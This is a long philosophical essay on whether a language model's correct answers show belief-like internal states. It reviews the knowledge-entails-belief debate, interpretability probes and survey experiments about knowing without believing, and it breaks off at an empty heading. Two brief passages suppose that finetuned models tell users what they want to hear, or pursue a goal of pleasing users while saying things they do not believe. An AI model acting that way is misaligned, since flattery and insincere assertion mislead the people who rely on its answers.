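# Whether an AI model's claims to know something show that it has belief-like internal representations

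## The argument from knowledge to internal representation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who use one often say that it knows things. For example, a current model will correctly answer that Elizabeth I of England died in 1603. It will give the same date in French or in the middle of a quiz, and it will not name her when asked who sat on the English throne in 1610. Someone who says the model knows when Elizabeth died may mean only that it answers such questions well. But the word can also suggest that a state inside the model represents the fact that she died in 1603, and that this state does for the model roughly what a belief does for a person.

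Three kinds of statement can be taken as a claim to knowledge, and each needs different evidence. The model may assert a proposition (p), the true-or-false content of a sentence, such as "Elizabeth I died in 1603." It may instead produce a self-report, such as "I know that Elizabeth I died in 1603", which is about the model as well as the queen. Or an observer may make an attribution, such as "the model knows that Elizabeth I died in 1603." A history book is enough to check the assertion but not the self-report, because a model can produce the words "I know" before a false date as fluently as before a true one. Checking the attribution also involves first deciding what knowing requires.

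Set out in full, the argument that leads from good answers to an inner state runs as follows:

1. The model gets p right in many settings.
2. So the model knows that p.
3. Whoever knows that p believes that p.
4. Whoever believes that p has an internal state that represents p.
5. So the model has a belief-like representation of p.

A belief-like representation is an internal state that carries the content p, tracks whether p is true and guides what the system does as a belief would. Steps 3 and 4 are general claims about knowing and believing, not specific to computers. Step 2 is a diagnosis that does not follow logically from step 1, just as a teacher cannot deduce from a good exam paper that the pupil knew the dates.

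The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case or regarding it as true. Believing in this sense needs no reflection and implies no doubt, so most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. Knowledge requires more than belief. It is factive, meaning that only truths can be known, so nobody can know that Elizabeth died in 1601, because she did not. The traditional analysis, which Edmund Gettier criticised in 1963, defines knowledge as justified true belief, and most later accounts modify that analysis but still require belief. Most epistemologists therefore accept step 3, the entailment thesis that knowing something entails believing it, though some philosophers and psychologists have described people who seem to know things they do not believe. The thesis concerns knowing that something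 is so. Gilbert Ryle distinguished this in 1949 from knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, and it is hard to see how knowing how could be a kind of belief. A sceptic could therefore say that step 1 describes only a skill at answering questions about Tudor monarchs.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable numerical strengths are called weights. The network takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. After "Elizabeth I died in the year", a good model gives 1603 a high probability and "banana" almost none. To write a longer answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

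Training sets the weights. In the first phase, pretraining, developers give the network the opening of a real passage and adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Pretraining usually uses trillions of words of text (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then finetune it on sample conversations, and after that on people's rankings of its replies, to favour helpful and honest ones. The best-known technique for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

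A language model passes text through a stack of layers to make a prediction. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and every layer recomputes these lists using information from earlier tokens, so the numbers at the word "died" come to reflect who died. These numbers, called activations, last only while the model processes one text, whereas its weights stay the same across conversations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use this difference to suggest where a model's beliefs might be located. A person who is asleep still believes that Elizabeth died in 1603, which philosophers call a dispositional belief. When the thought comes to mind, the belief is occurrent. In a model, the weights would store the dispositional representation and the activations would carry the occurrent one. A claim about what "the model" believes may therefore concern either the weights alone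 or an instance, meaning the model together with the text it is processing (its context window).

### From correct answers to belief

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) rejects as too simple what it considers the easiest argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that models reliably answer questions such as what the capital of France is, so it is natural to say that they know the answers, and knowing something means believing it.

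They first object to the move from correct answers to knowledge. People can learn about the world from things that know nothing. A dictionary carries information, and a walker can tell from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know about the animals. In the same way, a correct answer about Elizabeth shows that a user can learn the date from the model, but leaves open whether the model knows it. A language model is very different from snow, because the information in it shapes new sentences, for instance when the model computes how old Elizabeth's successor was at her death. But a database with a decent query language can do that sort of thing too.

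Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that some state inside the model represents Elizabeth's death in 1603. They reply that this doesn't make the state a belief, because not every representation is one. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if he isn't one, but believing it would be a mistake, even if the belief made him more confident in the kitchen. Truth is the standard by which a belief counts as correct or defective. In a model fresh from pretraining, however, training has shaped the internal states only to improve next-token probabilities. Such a model might contain a simplified, false picture of the world because the simplification makes the training text easier to learn, and that picture would not be defective by the standard of prediction. Truth is therefore not the standard for these states, so none of them is a belief.

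Finetuning may change this. If human raters reward true answers, training selects internal states partly because they contribute to truthfulness, and on this account those states can become beliefs. A camera could have the same effect, as could training text that developers chose because it was true, though not text that merely happened to be true. Oddly, this view implies that a base model and its finetuned version could both complete the sentence about Elizabeth with 1603, using much the same activations, and only the finetuned version would have a belief. If that is right, correct answers cannot show whether a model has beliefs unless we also know how it was trained.

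The case against beliefs in pretrained models seems less secure than the point about snow. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer a cruder version of that case, which claims that a bare language model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that a system's goal does not determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth, at least in some domains. Millière and Buckner call the mistake in the cruder argument the redescription fallacy. Hofweber and colleagues do not commit it, since they allow that a pretrained model may represent the world accurately, and their argument concerns what the representations are for. But the comparison with evolution raises a problem for them too. If truth can be the standard for human beliefs even though natural selection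 rewarded only reproduction, they need to explain why a state that survived training because it tracked the truth, and so improved prediction, must lack that standard.

Finetuning ties a model only loosely to the truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward what they believe to be true, and Herrmann and Levinstein describe finetuning as making models better at telling users what they want to hear.

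For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of credence, the strength with which someone believes a proposition. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model and add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes; call the sum as(p). Do the same for the replies that amount to no, and call that sum ds(p). The credence is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

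The division excludes evasive replies. If a model assigns a probability of 0.72 to yes-replies, 0.08 to no-replies and 0.20 to disclaimers about being an AI, its credence in p is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. "I am quite sure that p" does not count as a yes-reply because it combines assent to p with a comment on the model's own state, and one can be accurate when the other is not. This number can be computed for any model, including the pretrained models that have no beliefs on the same account, so a high value cannot show that a model has a belief about p.

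### Which theories of belief accept step 4

Hofweber and colleagues assume from the start that beliefs are internal states. Step 4, the move from believing to representing, relies on the same assumption, which philosophers of mind disagree about.

Representationalists accept step 4. On their view, to believe that p is to have an internal state with the content p that plays the role of belief. Jerry Fodor took such states to be sentences in a language of thought, which the believer can use to draw inferences and work out how to get what she wants. Fred Dretske's basic notion was a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only if p holds. He thought belief requires an integrated set of these subsystems, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept most of this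 view. But anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and it is implausible that the mind stores a separate representation for each. Representationalists usually call the extra beliefs implicit and explain them as quickly derivable from what the mind does store. So even for them, step 4 strictly holds only for explicit beliefs. A model might store Elizabeth's date of death without having a separate state for the proposition that she was dead by 1700.

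Dispositionalists reject step 4 as an account of what belief is. On their view, to believe that p is to be disposed to act, reason and react as if p, whatever the internal cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States as a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what goes on in his head. A dispositionalist can grant that, as a matter of engineering, nothing could behave like Rudolfo without internal representations, and still hold that the belief consists in the dispositions those representations produce. Many recent dispositionalists also count private reactions, such as feeling surprise on discovering that p is false. On their version, a model could answer every question correctly and still lack part of what believing involves.

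Interpretationists also reject step 4. For them, a system believes that p if treating it as rational, and as believing that p, predicts its behaviour well enough. Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. If a neighbour boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls, the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of all these acts together. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs by this test, but the test is not trivial to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious obstacle to language models passing it, because a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal. They see two replies worth developing. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have a stable goal, such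 as pleasing the user, and say things it does not believe.

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, classify views of these last two sorts as superficialist. They observe that, among older writers, only those who leaned far enough towards superficialism credited thermostats and chess computers with beliefs. Language models might count as believers on a wider range of theories if their representations are complex enough.

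That may well be so, but the five-step argument has to use "believes" in one sense throughout, and in either sense its conclusion needs evidence from inside the model. In the dispositional sense, a model that gets Elizabeth's death right in enough settings, and draws the right consequences from it, meets much of the standard for believing it, but this doesn't show that the model has an internal representation. In the representational sense, step 4 is close to a definition, but answering well is no longer enough for step 2. If knowing requires believing, and believing requires an internal state, an observer who has seen only answers has not yet seen what would make the attribution of knowledge true.

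### Looking inside

Such evidence is easier to get for a model than for a brain, because researchers can read every activation, alter any of them and run the same text again. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief do not require an internal representation of truth, but they recommend looking for one anyway because, with models, internal access is good and behavioural evidence is poor. Internal access is still as good, but the claim that behavioural evidence is poor has weakened since 2024. Coding agents, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, make plans and revise them over many steps.

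Researchers' main tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property of a text from the model's activations alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such a result might mislead, because the activations could merely preserve the list of moves, and a powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from that list.

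Steering tests whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations along a chosen direction and checking whether the output changes to match. When researchers changed the Othello model's activations along a direction that corresponds to the colour of a square, its predicted moves shifted towards those that would suit the altered board. Later work suggests that the model also relies on a collection of local rules, so the result is evidence that it represents the position, but does not show that it reasons from that representation systematically.

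Millière and Buckner match these methods to two conditions that philosophers commonly place on representation. The state must carry information about a feature, which a probe can test, and the system must use that information, which an intervention such as steering can test. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more before a state counts as belief-like, and set four standards. A state that passes both tests might still be only a link in a causal chain, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a way to check for error using grammar. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. If a probe decodes "plural" from the activations, and shifting them to "singular" corrects the verb, there is some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. This check requires a prior view of what the state has the function of representing, which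 is the question that Hofweber and colleagues raised about truth. Without such a view, the corrected verb shows that the state was a cause of the output but leaves open whether the state was ever in error.

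## People who are said to know what they do not believe

Philosophers have long argued about step 3, the claim that whoever knows something also believes it. In 1966 Colin Radford described a student named Jean who feels quite certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, including the date of Elizabeth I's death, he gets many of them right. He feels that he is guessing, so his success surprises him, and he concludes that he must know some English history after all. Radford found it plausible that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it. Jean had once learned the date and retained it, so on Radford's view he remembered it, and remembering it was enough for knowing it.

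Many defenders of step 3 replied that if Jean lacked the belief, he could not have the knowledge either. David Armstrong's 1969 reply came to dominate. He thought Jean's case was not clear enough to test any analysis of knowledge, and that philosophers should first build a theory on more secure evidence and then see what it implies about Jean. In 1988, when hardly anyone was still discussing the case, Radford answered that perhaps it was clear, and that his colleagues had missed this because they had considered too narrow a range of examples.

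Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, object that unclear cases can be evidence too. Suppose two theories agree about every clear case, but only one predicts that in cases like Jean's the knowledge will seem clear and the belief doubtful. If people do react that way, their reaction favours that theory. They also complain that epistemologists rarely argue for step 3 and mostly wait for someone to produce a convincing counterexample, a position that is easy to hold if unclear cases can be dismissed. Radford had thought that the dispute depended on what English speakers would say, so Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked some English speakers about such cases.

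### What the passers-by answered

The researchers offered people on the University of Wisconsin at Madison campus a candy bar for filling in a short questionnaire. Each person read one story and answered one yes-or-no question about it. Some said whether the main character knew a certain proposition, and others said whether the character believed it. The two versions differed only in that word. Thirty people answered each version for each of the five stories.

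The case of the unconfident examinee resembles Jean's but gives more background. Kate has studied the date of Elizabeth's death many times and recited it to a friend a few hours before the exam. When she reaches the question, she waits confidently for the date to come back to her. Then the teacher announces that one minute is left, and Kate panics. The date still doesn't come to her, so she decides that she will have to guess and writes 1603.

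Ben, the absent-minded driver, has read an email saying that a bridge on his route to work is closed, and has grumbled about the detour. The next morning, while listening to an album, he drives straight past his turning and on towards the bridge. Juliet, the prejudiced professor, says that student athletes are as capable as her other students. A study by her department chair and her own records support this, but she still treats the athletes as less intelligent. Jamie has just watched part of a horror film in which aliens hatch in taps. She calls it unrealistic, but when her friend goes to pour a glass of water, she shouts at her to stop. Tim has two years of evidence that his wife is having an affair, including a confession that she took back when he treated it as a joke. He insists that she would never cheat, yet he is far more anxious than he used to be when she comes home late.

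| Story | "Knows" | "Believes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfident examinee (Kate) | 87% | 37% | 50 points |
| Prejudiced professor (Juliet) | 63% | 23% | 40 points |
| Frightened film-watcher (Jamie) | 83% | 30% | 53 points |
| Absent-minded driver (Ben) | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| Self-deceived husband (Tim) | 87% | 67% | 20 points |
| All five | 77% | 41% | 36 points |

The difference is statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie individually. For Ben and Tim, the difference is in the same direction but could be due to chance. Two thirds of the people asked whether Tim believes that his wife is cheating said yes.

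Nobody answered both questions, so the table doesn't directly show that any single person would say that Kate knew the date and didn't believe it. A little arithmetic gets most of the way there. Assume that the two groups of thirty represent the same population, and let K be the share of it that grants Kate knowledge and B the share that grants her belief. The people who grant her both cannot be more numerous than the people who grant her belief. So

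share granting knowledge and denying belief = K − (share granting both) ≥ K − B = 87 − 37 = 50 per cent.

The share also cannot exceed 63 per cent, because only 63 per cent deny that she has the belief. But the groups have just thirty people each, so the 95 per cent margin of error on a difference between two of them is about 21 points, and the true minimum might be nearer 30 per cent than 50.

A more mundane explanation is that people avoid "believes" when "knows" would also be true, much as it is odd to say that someone ate some of the cake when he ate all of it. One of the control stories provides evidence against this. When a man watched a tree fall over in his back yard, nearly everyone was willing to say that he knew it had fallen or, in the other version, that he believed it. People were not just saying yes to everything, since almost nobody attributed either state to a woman who was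 about to get an unexpected late charge for a bill. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also tried a version in which Kate writes the wrong date, 1613. She doesn't know the date, so "knows" would not be true, but only 27 per cent attributed belief to her. That control seems weaker than the tree story, because Kate's wrong answer gives readers a further reason to think that she was only guessing.

In everyday English "thinks" is a more common word for what philosophers call belief, so another group read the same stories and answered questions that used "thinks" instead of "believes". The change made little difference for Juliet, Jamie and Ben, with 39 per cent saying yes for "thinks" and 34 per cent for "believes". It mattered most for Kate, the examinee, whose story is the closest to Radford's. When asked whether she thought that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77 per cent said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel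 suspect that some people took "thinks" to mean something like guessing. When Mark Phelan repeated the examinee study, he found a similar pattern overall, but only 50 per cent said yes for "thinks".

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked another forty people whether, in general, someone can know that something is true without believing it. Twenty-one said yes. The researchers hesitate to rely on this result because people without philosophical training sometimes also deny that knowledge requires truth.

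### Being able to get it right and tending to act on it

Anyone who gives up step 3 needs another account of how knowing and believing are related. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel take theirs from Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that "know" is a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. On this capacity-tendency account, to know that p is to be able to get p right, while to believe that p is to tend to act and think as if p. Someone can have a capacity without the matching tendency. A juggler, for example, may be able to keep six balls in the air but still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet is able to act on what she has learned about athletes but mostly doesn't, and Ben can recall that the bridge is closed but tends to forget it. Kate and Jamie perhaps lack the tendency only for a minute or so. Later philosophers, including Joseph Margolis and Robert Shope, concluded that one can know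 without believing, though Ryle himself did not.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel think the five characters clearly know, but are on the vague border between believing and not believing, because their dispositions conflict. This account is more cautious than the paper's title suggests. They add that perhaps nobody can have the capacity without at least a little of the tendency. This would explain why answers about belief were so divided and why Armstrong found Jean's case unclear.

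If the account is right, step 2 of the five-step argument follows easily from step 1, because getting Elizabeth's death right in many settings is good evidence of being able to get it right. But step 3 then fails, because a model could have that ability without a settled tendency to reason or act as if she died in 1603. Knowledge might still be evidence of something inside the model. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel count Kate as knowing on the assumption that her "1603" came from the right kind of trace of her earlier learning. They distrust talk of storage and retrieval in the mind, but they say it is as though knowledge required only that the information be somewhere in store and available to guide action. An argument could therefore go from knowledge to such a trace without mentioning belief. The trace would have to be a source of right answers, but the argument would not show that it also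 affects the model's reasoning and actions as a belief would.

### Belief as information in store

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, think that Kate does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603. She lacks the occurrent belief, the conscious thought of the date, but knowledge cannot require that, or people would know almost nothing while they slept. It requires only dispositional belief, which Rose and Schaffer define as information available to the mind for endorsement. Kate has the date in her memory, it presumably guided her when she wrote it down, and she may well recall it later that day. Despite the name, this view is not quite dispositionalism, because it depends on what information Kate has stored and not on how she acts and reacts.

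One objection is that if Kate is disposed to endorse the date, she ought to endorse it when she is asked for it in the exam. Rose and Schaffer reply that circumstances can mask a disposition. A fragile glass in careful packaging does not shatter when something strikes it, but it is still fragile. On their account, Kate's panic masks her disposition to endorse the date in the same way.

Before testing this, they checked the original result with a better design, asking the same 35 people both questions about Kate. Eighteen (51 per cent) said that she knew but did not believe, ten said that she did both, four said that she only believed, and three said that she did neither. They asked another group whether Kate "actually" knew and "actually" believed, to stop people from answering as Kate herself would, and 16 out of 32 said that she knew but did not believe. So the calculation from the Wisconsin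 figures was about right, and individuals do give the combination of answers that step 3 rules out.

Rose and Schaffer then added a note in brackets to the belief question, explaining that Kate would count as believing the date if it was still somewhere in her mind, whether or not she could access it. With this note, 28 of 46 people (61 per cent) said that Kate both knew and believed the date, and only nine (20 per cent) said that she knew it but did not believe it. Jamie's story produced similar results, with 25 of 40 people choosing both knowledge and belief and seven choosing knowledge alone.

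The bracketed words may simply tell people what to count as belief, whatever they would ordinarily mean by it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe raised a version of this worry with Rose and Schaffer, who responded with a subtler experiment. They added Dave, who had studied with Kate and was asleep in bed during the exam. They first asked whether Dave believed, while asleep, that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 83 per cent said yes. Then they asked about Kate, using the plain word "believe". This time 25 of 53 people (47 per cent) said she both knew and believed it, and ten (19 per cent) said she knew it but did not believe it. In a version of Jamie's story with a sleeping friend, the figures were 54 and 24 per cent.

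The sleeper experiment is the most persuasive of these because the question about Kate had not changed. It suggests that many people have a sense of "believes" in which Kate believes, and that the original story's focus on her feelings leads them away from it. But it doesn't show that ordinary speakers accept step 3. Across Rose and Schaffer's rewordings, between 22 and 31 per cent of the people who granted knowledge still denied belief. In the sleeper version of Kate's story, the largest group, though less than half, granted her both knowledge and belief, and twelve of the 53 people now denied her both.

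Rose and Schaffer treat Juliet differently, because nothing is temporarily blocking her. They suspect that disapproval of her prejudice makes people more likely to say she knows, since earlier experiments found that people attribute knowledge more readily when they condemn what someone does. To remove the disapproval, they wrote a story about an absent-minded Juliet who thinks all morning that it is Saturday but teaches her Wednesday class as usual. Of 42 people, 26 (62 per cent) said that the prejudiced Juliet knows without believing, but only 12 of 43 (28 per cent) said this of the absent-minded one.

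This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks from the figures, because the two stories differ in more than their moral content. The prejudiced Juliet consciously accepts the truth but acts against it, whereas the absent-minded Juliet consciously accepts a falsehood but acts on the truth. Someone who thinks that knowledge depends on what a person would say on reflection would expect fewer people to attribute knowledge to the absent-minded Juliet, even if moral disapproval had no effect. Rose and Schaffer also allow that moral judgement may be a proper part of how people use these words, in which case Juliet might be a new kind of counterexample.

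Rose and Schaffer also have a fair complaint against the capacity-tendency account. All five characters seem able to get the proposition right without consistently acting on it, so if the account were correct, one would expect a clear gap in every story, but only three had one. Perhaps the tendency is stronger in Ben and Tim than in the others. Rose and Schaffer accept that one could try to argue this, but point out that Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel had not.

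### A dog, a cash register and thin belief

Panic cannot explain every case in which people attribute knowledge without belief. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (Murray, Sytsma and Livengood, 2013) reports four further studies, whose stories included three non-human agents: a border collie, a cash register and God. The collie, Cassie, answers simple sums by barking, for example four times for 2 + 2. *Belief through Thick and Thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2015) reports that 28 per cent of participants said that Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but does not believe it. Nothing prevents Cassie from retrieving the answer, and the question was not about a particular moment, so it is hard to explain these replies by saying that participants looked for a conscious thought and found it blocked.

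The most striking result involved a human, Karen, whose parents taught her at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still accepts this and holds that the earth does not revolve around the sun, but in her university physics exam she marks the statement that it does as true and gets full marks. Of the participants, 46 per cent said that she knows that the earth revolves around the sun but does not believe it. The story more or less states that she does not believe it, so the odd part is that so many people said she knows it. Apparently, being able to give the answer her teachers want was enough for roughly half of the participants to call it knowledge. If people judge language models by the same standard, then when they say a model knows something, we can infer little about whether they think the model believes it.

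The cash register is the only machine in the set, so it would be the closest comparison to an AI model. Buckwalter and colleagues say the results of the other studies were comparable to Cassie's, but they give no figures for the register and did not include it in their own experiments.

Murray and colleagues argue that the capacity-tendency account cannot explain their results. They instead propose the conviction account, on which belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent. Cassie may have the sums without assenting to anything, and Karen withholds her assent. Step 3 is false on either account.

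Buckwalter and colleagues agree about assent but not about step 3. They distinguish two senses of "belief". To have a thin belief that p is only to represent p as true and store it as information. A person can do this without liking p, feeling convinced of it, being ready to assert it or making plans that depend on it. A thick belief is a thin belief plus something of this sort, such as emotional endorsement, open avowal or acting on p. On this view, Karen has a thin belief that the earth revolves around the sun, and step 3 is true as long as "believes" means "thinly believes".

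They tested the distinction in two ways. In one condition, they kept the question "Does Karen believe ...?" and added a sentence in which Karen tells her friends that she cannot deny the evidence from her class. In another, they kept the original story and asked whether Karen, "at least on some level", thinks that the earth revolves around the sun. They did the same with Cassie, who in the thicker version barks the right answer to help other dogs with their sums. Karen's story had 329 participants and Cassie's had 322.

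| | Karen | Cassie |
|---|---|---|
| Belief granted: original story, "believe" | 11% | 48% |
| Belief granted: thicker story, "believe" | 61% | 66% |
| Belief granted: original story, "at least on some level ... think" | 66% | 70% |
| Knowledge granted and belief denied: original story, "believe" | 37% | 16% |
| Knowledge granted and belief denied: original story, "at least on some level ... think" | 12% | 8% |

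The combination that step 3 rules out nearly disappears when participants are asked the thin question. Buckwalter and colleagues had set 15 per cent as the highest acceptable rate, because in earlier studies between 10 and 20 per cent of people attributed knowledge of falsehoods, and nobody takes that as a serious reason to doubt that knowledge requires truth. This standard seems reasonable. In a similar experiment about God, 61 per cent of participants said that God knows that 2 + 2 = 4, and 7 per cent gave the combination that step 3 rules out.

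The words "at least on some level" might get a yes for nearly anything. When Buckwalter and colleagues added them to the knowledge question about Karen as well, 80 per cent granted knowledge, 81 per cent granted thin belief, and 8 per cent granted knowledge without thin belief. They also asked about Sloan, a student who has never attended his astronomy class and picks the right value of the gravitational constant at random. Only 28 per cent said that on some level he thinks it is the right value, and 23 per cent said that he believes it. So even with the added words, most people did not count his lucky guess as belief.

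The phrase still accounts for much of the effect. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel had already tried the bare verb "thinks", and for Juliet, Jamie and Ben together, agreement was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for "knows". Changing the verb alone did not raise attributions of belief to the level of attributions of knowledge. In Karen's case at least, they reach that level when the wording prompts respondents to look for any part of the person that has the information.

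Buckwalter and colleagues also offer two arguments for the thin version of step 3 that don't depend on surveys. One is that knowing p is a way of taking p to be true, and so a form of thin belief. Someone who agrees with Ryle that knowing is a capacity is unlikely to accept this. The other starts from the ways people can challenge an assertion, by saying "That isn't true", "You don't know that" or "You don't believe that". All three challenges would work if people should assert only what they know, and if knowledge requires both truth and belief. But "You don't believe that" sounds like an accusation of insincerity, and it would work just as well if speakers were only required to be sincere. The belief it denies also looks more like the thick kind, which involves assent, than like stored information.

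Epistemologists may only ever have had thin belief in mind. Buckwalter and colleagues quote a textbook by Richard Feldman in which believing something is just taking it to be true. Reading "belief" this way rescues step 3 but makes step 4 trivial, because thinly believing p already consists in representing and storing p. It also weakens the conclusion, because a belief-like representation has to guide what the system does as a belief would, and a thin belief need not. Karen stores the information about the earth and uses it to pass an exam, but she would defend the opposite view. From "Karen knows" one may infer only that she has stored the information. A state that also shapes what she goes on to say and do would be closer to thick belief, and many people reject step 3 when it is about thick belief.

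### Several kinds of believing

"Believes" may be ambiguous in another way. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) reports three studies with 1,843 American adults on whether people distinguish beliefs that serve to represent the world accurately from beliefs that serve another purpose, such as showing loyalty. In the paper's example, Jane and Jack both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane has studied the research and uses her belief to predict what the markets will do. Jack's belief comes from his political identity and signals that identity to his friends.

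In their first study, which analysed responses from 383 people, Vesga and colleagues kept the content of a belief the same and varied its role. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity. In one version Adam cares about the truth and goes by the evidence he has. In the other he cares about being loyal and would resist strong evidence. Participants who read the loyalty version, or one of three similar stories about faith, moral commitment or identity, were more likely to describe the character's attitude with "believes" rather than "thinks". They were also more likely to say that he "decided to believe" it, and less likely to find it natural to give his belief a percentage. The differences remained when the researchers took account of how certain the character seemed.

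The second study tested the reverse inference. Participants learned that one person had said "I believe that there is alien life on earth" and another "I think that there is alien life on earth". They judged the person who said "think" more likely to follow the evidence, to care about accuracy and to give up the view if new evidence went against it. They made similar judgements about four other claims, including one that artificial intelligence will never achieve human-like consciousness.

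Vesga and colleagues were not testing step 3, but their results make the earlier surveys harder to interpret. If "believes" often suggests commitment or loyalty, some people may have denied that Cassie believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because a dog has no such commitment to arithmetic, while accepting that she has the sum right. This cannot explain all the results, because "thinks" did hardly better than "believes" in Juliet's, Jamie's and Ben's stories, even though people prefer "thinks" for beliefs that follow the evidence.

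### From words to minds

The surveys measure how people apply the words "know" and "believe", which is indirect evidence about the concepts behind the words. The characters are fictional, so readers have to decide for themselves whether the date was still in Kate's memory when she wrote it down. The evidence also comes largely from Americans, and Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel warn that their results may be specific to a culture.

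Vesga and colleagues think we can cautiously infer something about minds from the concepts people use to describe them. People use their everyday psychology to predict what others will do, so if they systematically distinguish two kinds of belief, the distinction plausibly tracks a real difference. This argument gives only weak support, because a distinction can help people make predictions without corresponding to two kinds of internal state, as interpretationists would point out. The support is weaker still for language models, because people developed these concepts for dealing with one another. People may also decide that someone knows something without first working out what she believes, in which case they would not be making a judgement about belief.

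Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wanted to show that Radford's reaction to Jean was not peculiar, and they did not claim that a survey could refute step 3. They were right about the reaction, since about half of Rose and Schaffer's participants shared it when asked plainly about Kate. That is enough reason for philosophers not to treat step 3 as obvious, as Murray and colleagues also conclude. Step 3 may still be true in a thin or stored-information sense, and the people who deny it may have another sense in mind.

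Someone who wants to argue from a model's knowledge to its beliefs therefore has to say which sense of "believes" they mean and defend step 3 in that sense. The step is easiest to defend if believing something requires only having the information stored. Readers have to assume that Kate, a fictional character, has the information stored, but researchers can try to measure whether a language model does. They can try this even when the model, rather like Kate before she picked up her pencil, holds a correct answer that it does not give.

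## How people decide that a person or a machine knows

An observer might conclude in either of two ways that a model knows when Elizabeth died. She might first decide that the model believes the date is 1603, and then check that the belief is true and well founded. In that case, her saying "it knows" means that she thinks she has detected a belief. Or she might attribute knowledge directly, perhaps because the model gave the right date, without considering belief at all. The surveys about Kate and Juliet cannot show which route people took, because they recorded only people's verdicts.

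*Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021) argues that people can directly recognise what someone knows, without first working out what that person believes. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states theory of mind. Since the late 1970s they have studied it mainly by testing whether subjects understand false beliefs, because someone who correctly predicts what a mistaken person will do cannot simply be going by how things are. Phillips and colleagues think this focus on belief has hidden a more basic ability, which is to recognise who knows what. They identify knowledge by four features: only truths can be known, knowing is more than having a true belief, other people can know things that you don't, and knowledge is not tied to one of the senses.

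### Apes, monkeys and children

Some of their evidence comes from animals. In one experiment, chimpanzees competed with another chimpanzee for hidden food. They were more willing to go for the better food if their rival had not seen where it ended up, so they seemed to distinguish a rival who knew from one who didn't. But they behaved the same way whether the rival was ignorant of where the food was or had a false belief about it. In another experiment, rhesus monkeys saw a person watch an object go into one of two boxes. They looked longer when she reached into the other box, as if surprised. If the object had changed boxes while she was looking away, they looked equally long whichever box she reached into. A few recent studies suggest that great apes do understand false beliefs, though researchers disagree about how to interpret the results.

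These animals might be tracking true belief rather than knowledge. Other experiments tested this by removing food from a container and putting it back while the experimenter couldn't see. Her belief about where the food was remained true, but only by luck. Apes and monkeys failed to predict that she would act on this belief, although they predicted correctly when she had watched the food being removed and returned. This is the best evidence in the review that the animals respond to something narrower than true belief.

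Children also learn to judge what others know before they learn to judge what others falsely believe. Three-year-olds can often say whether someone knows what is in a closed box, based on whether that person has looked inside. Most children are at least four before they can say where a person with a false belief thinks an object is. The order is the same among deaf children, children with autism and children in several non-Western cultures. The evidence from adults' automatic reactions is weaker, and Phillips and colleagues concede that the experiments may not be suited to detecting automatic theory of mind.

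They suggest that recognising knowledge comes first because it helps us learn from others. If I don't know which of two boxes a ball is in, I can't use the fact that you know to predict where you will look, but I can ask you. English fits this idea, since we can say that someone knows where the ball is but not that she "believes where" it is. If this is right, using a language model as a source gives people an obvious reason to say that it knows things, and that reason would apply equally well to a source that had no beliefs.

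### How quickly people judge

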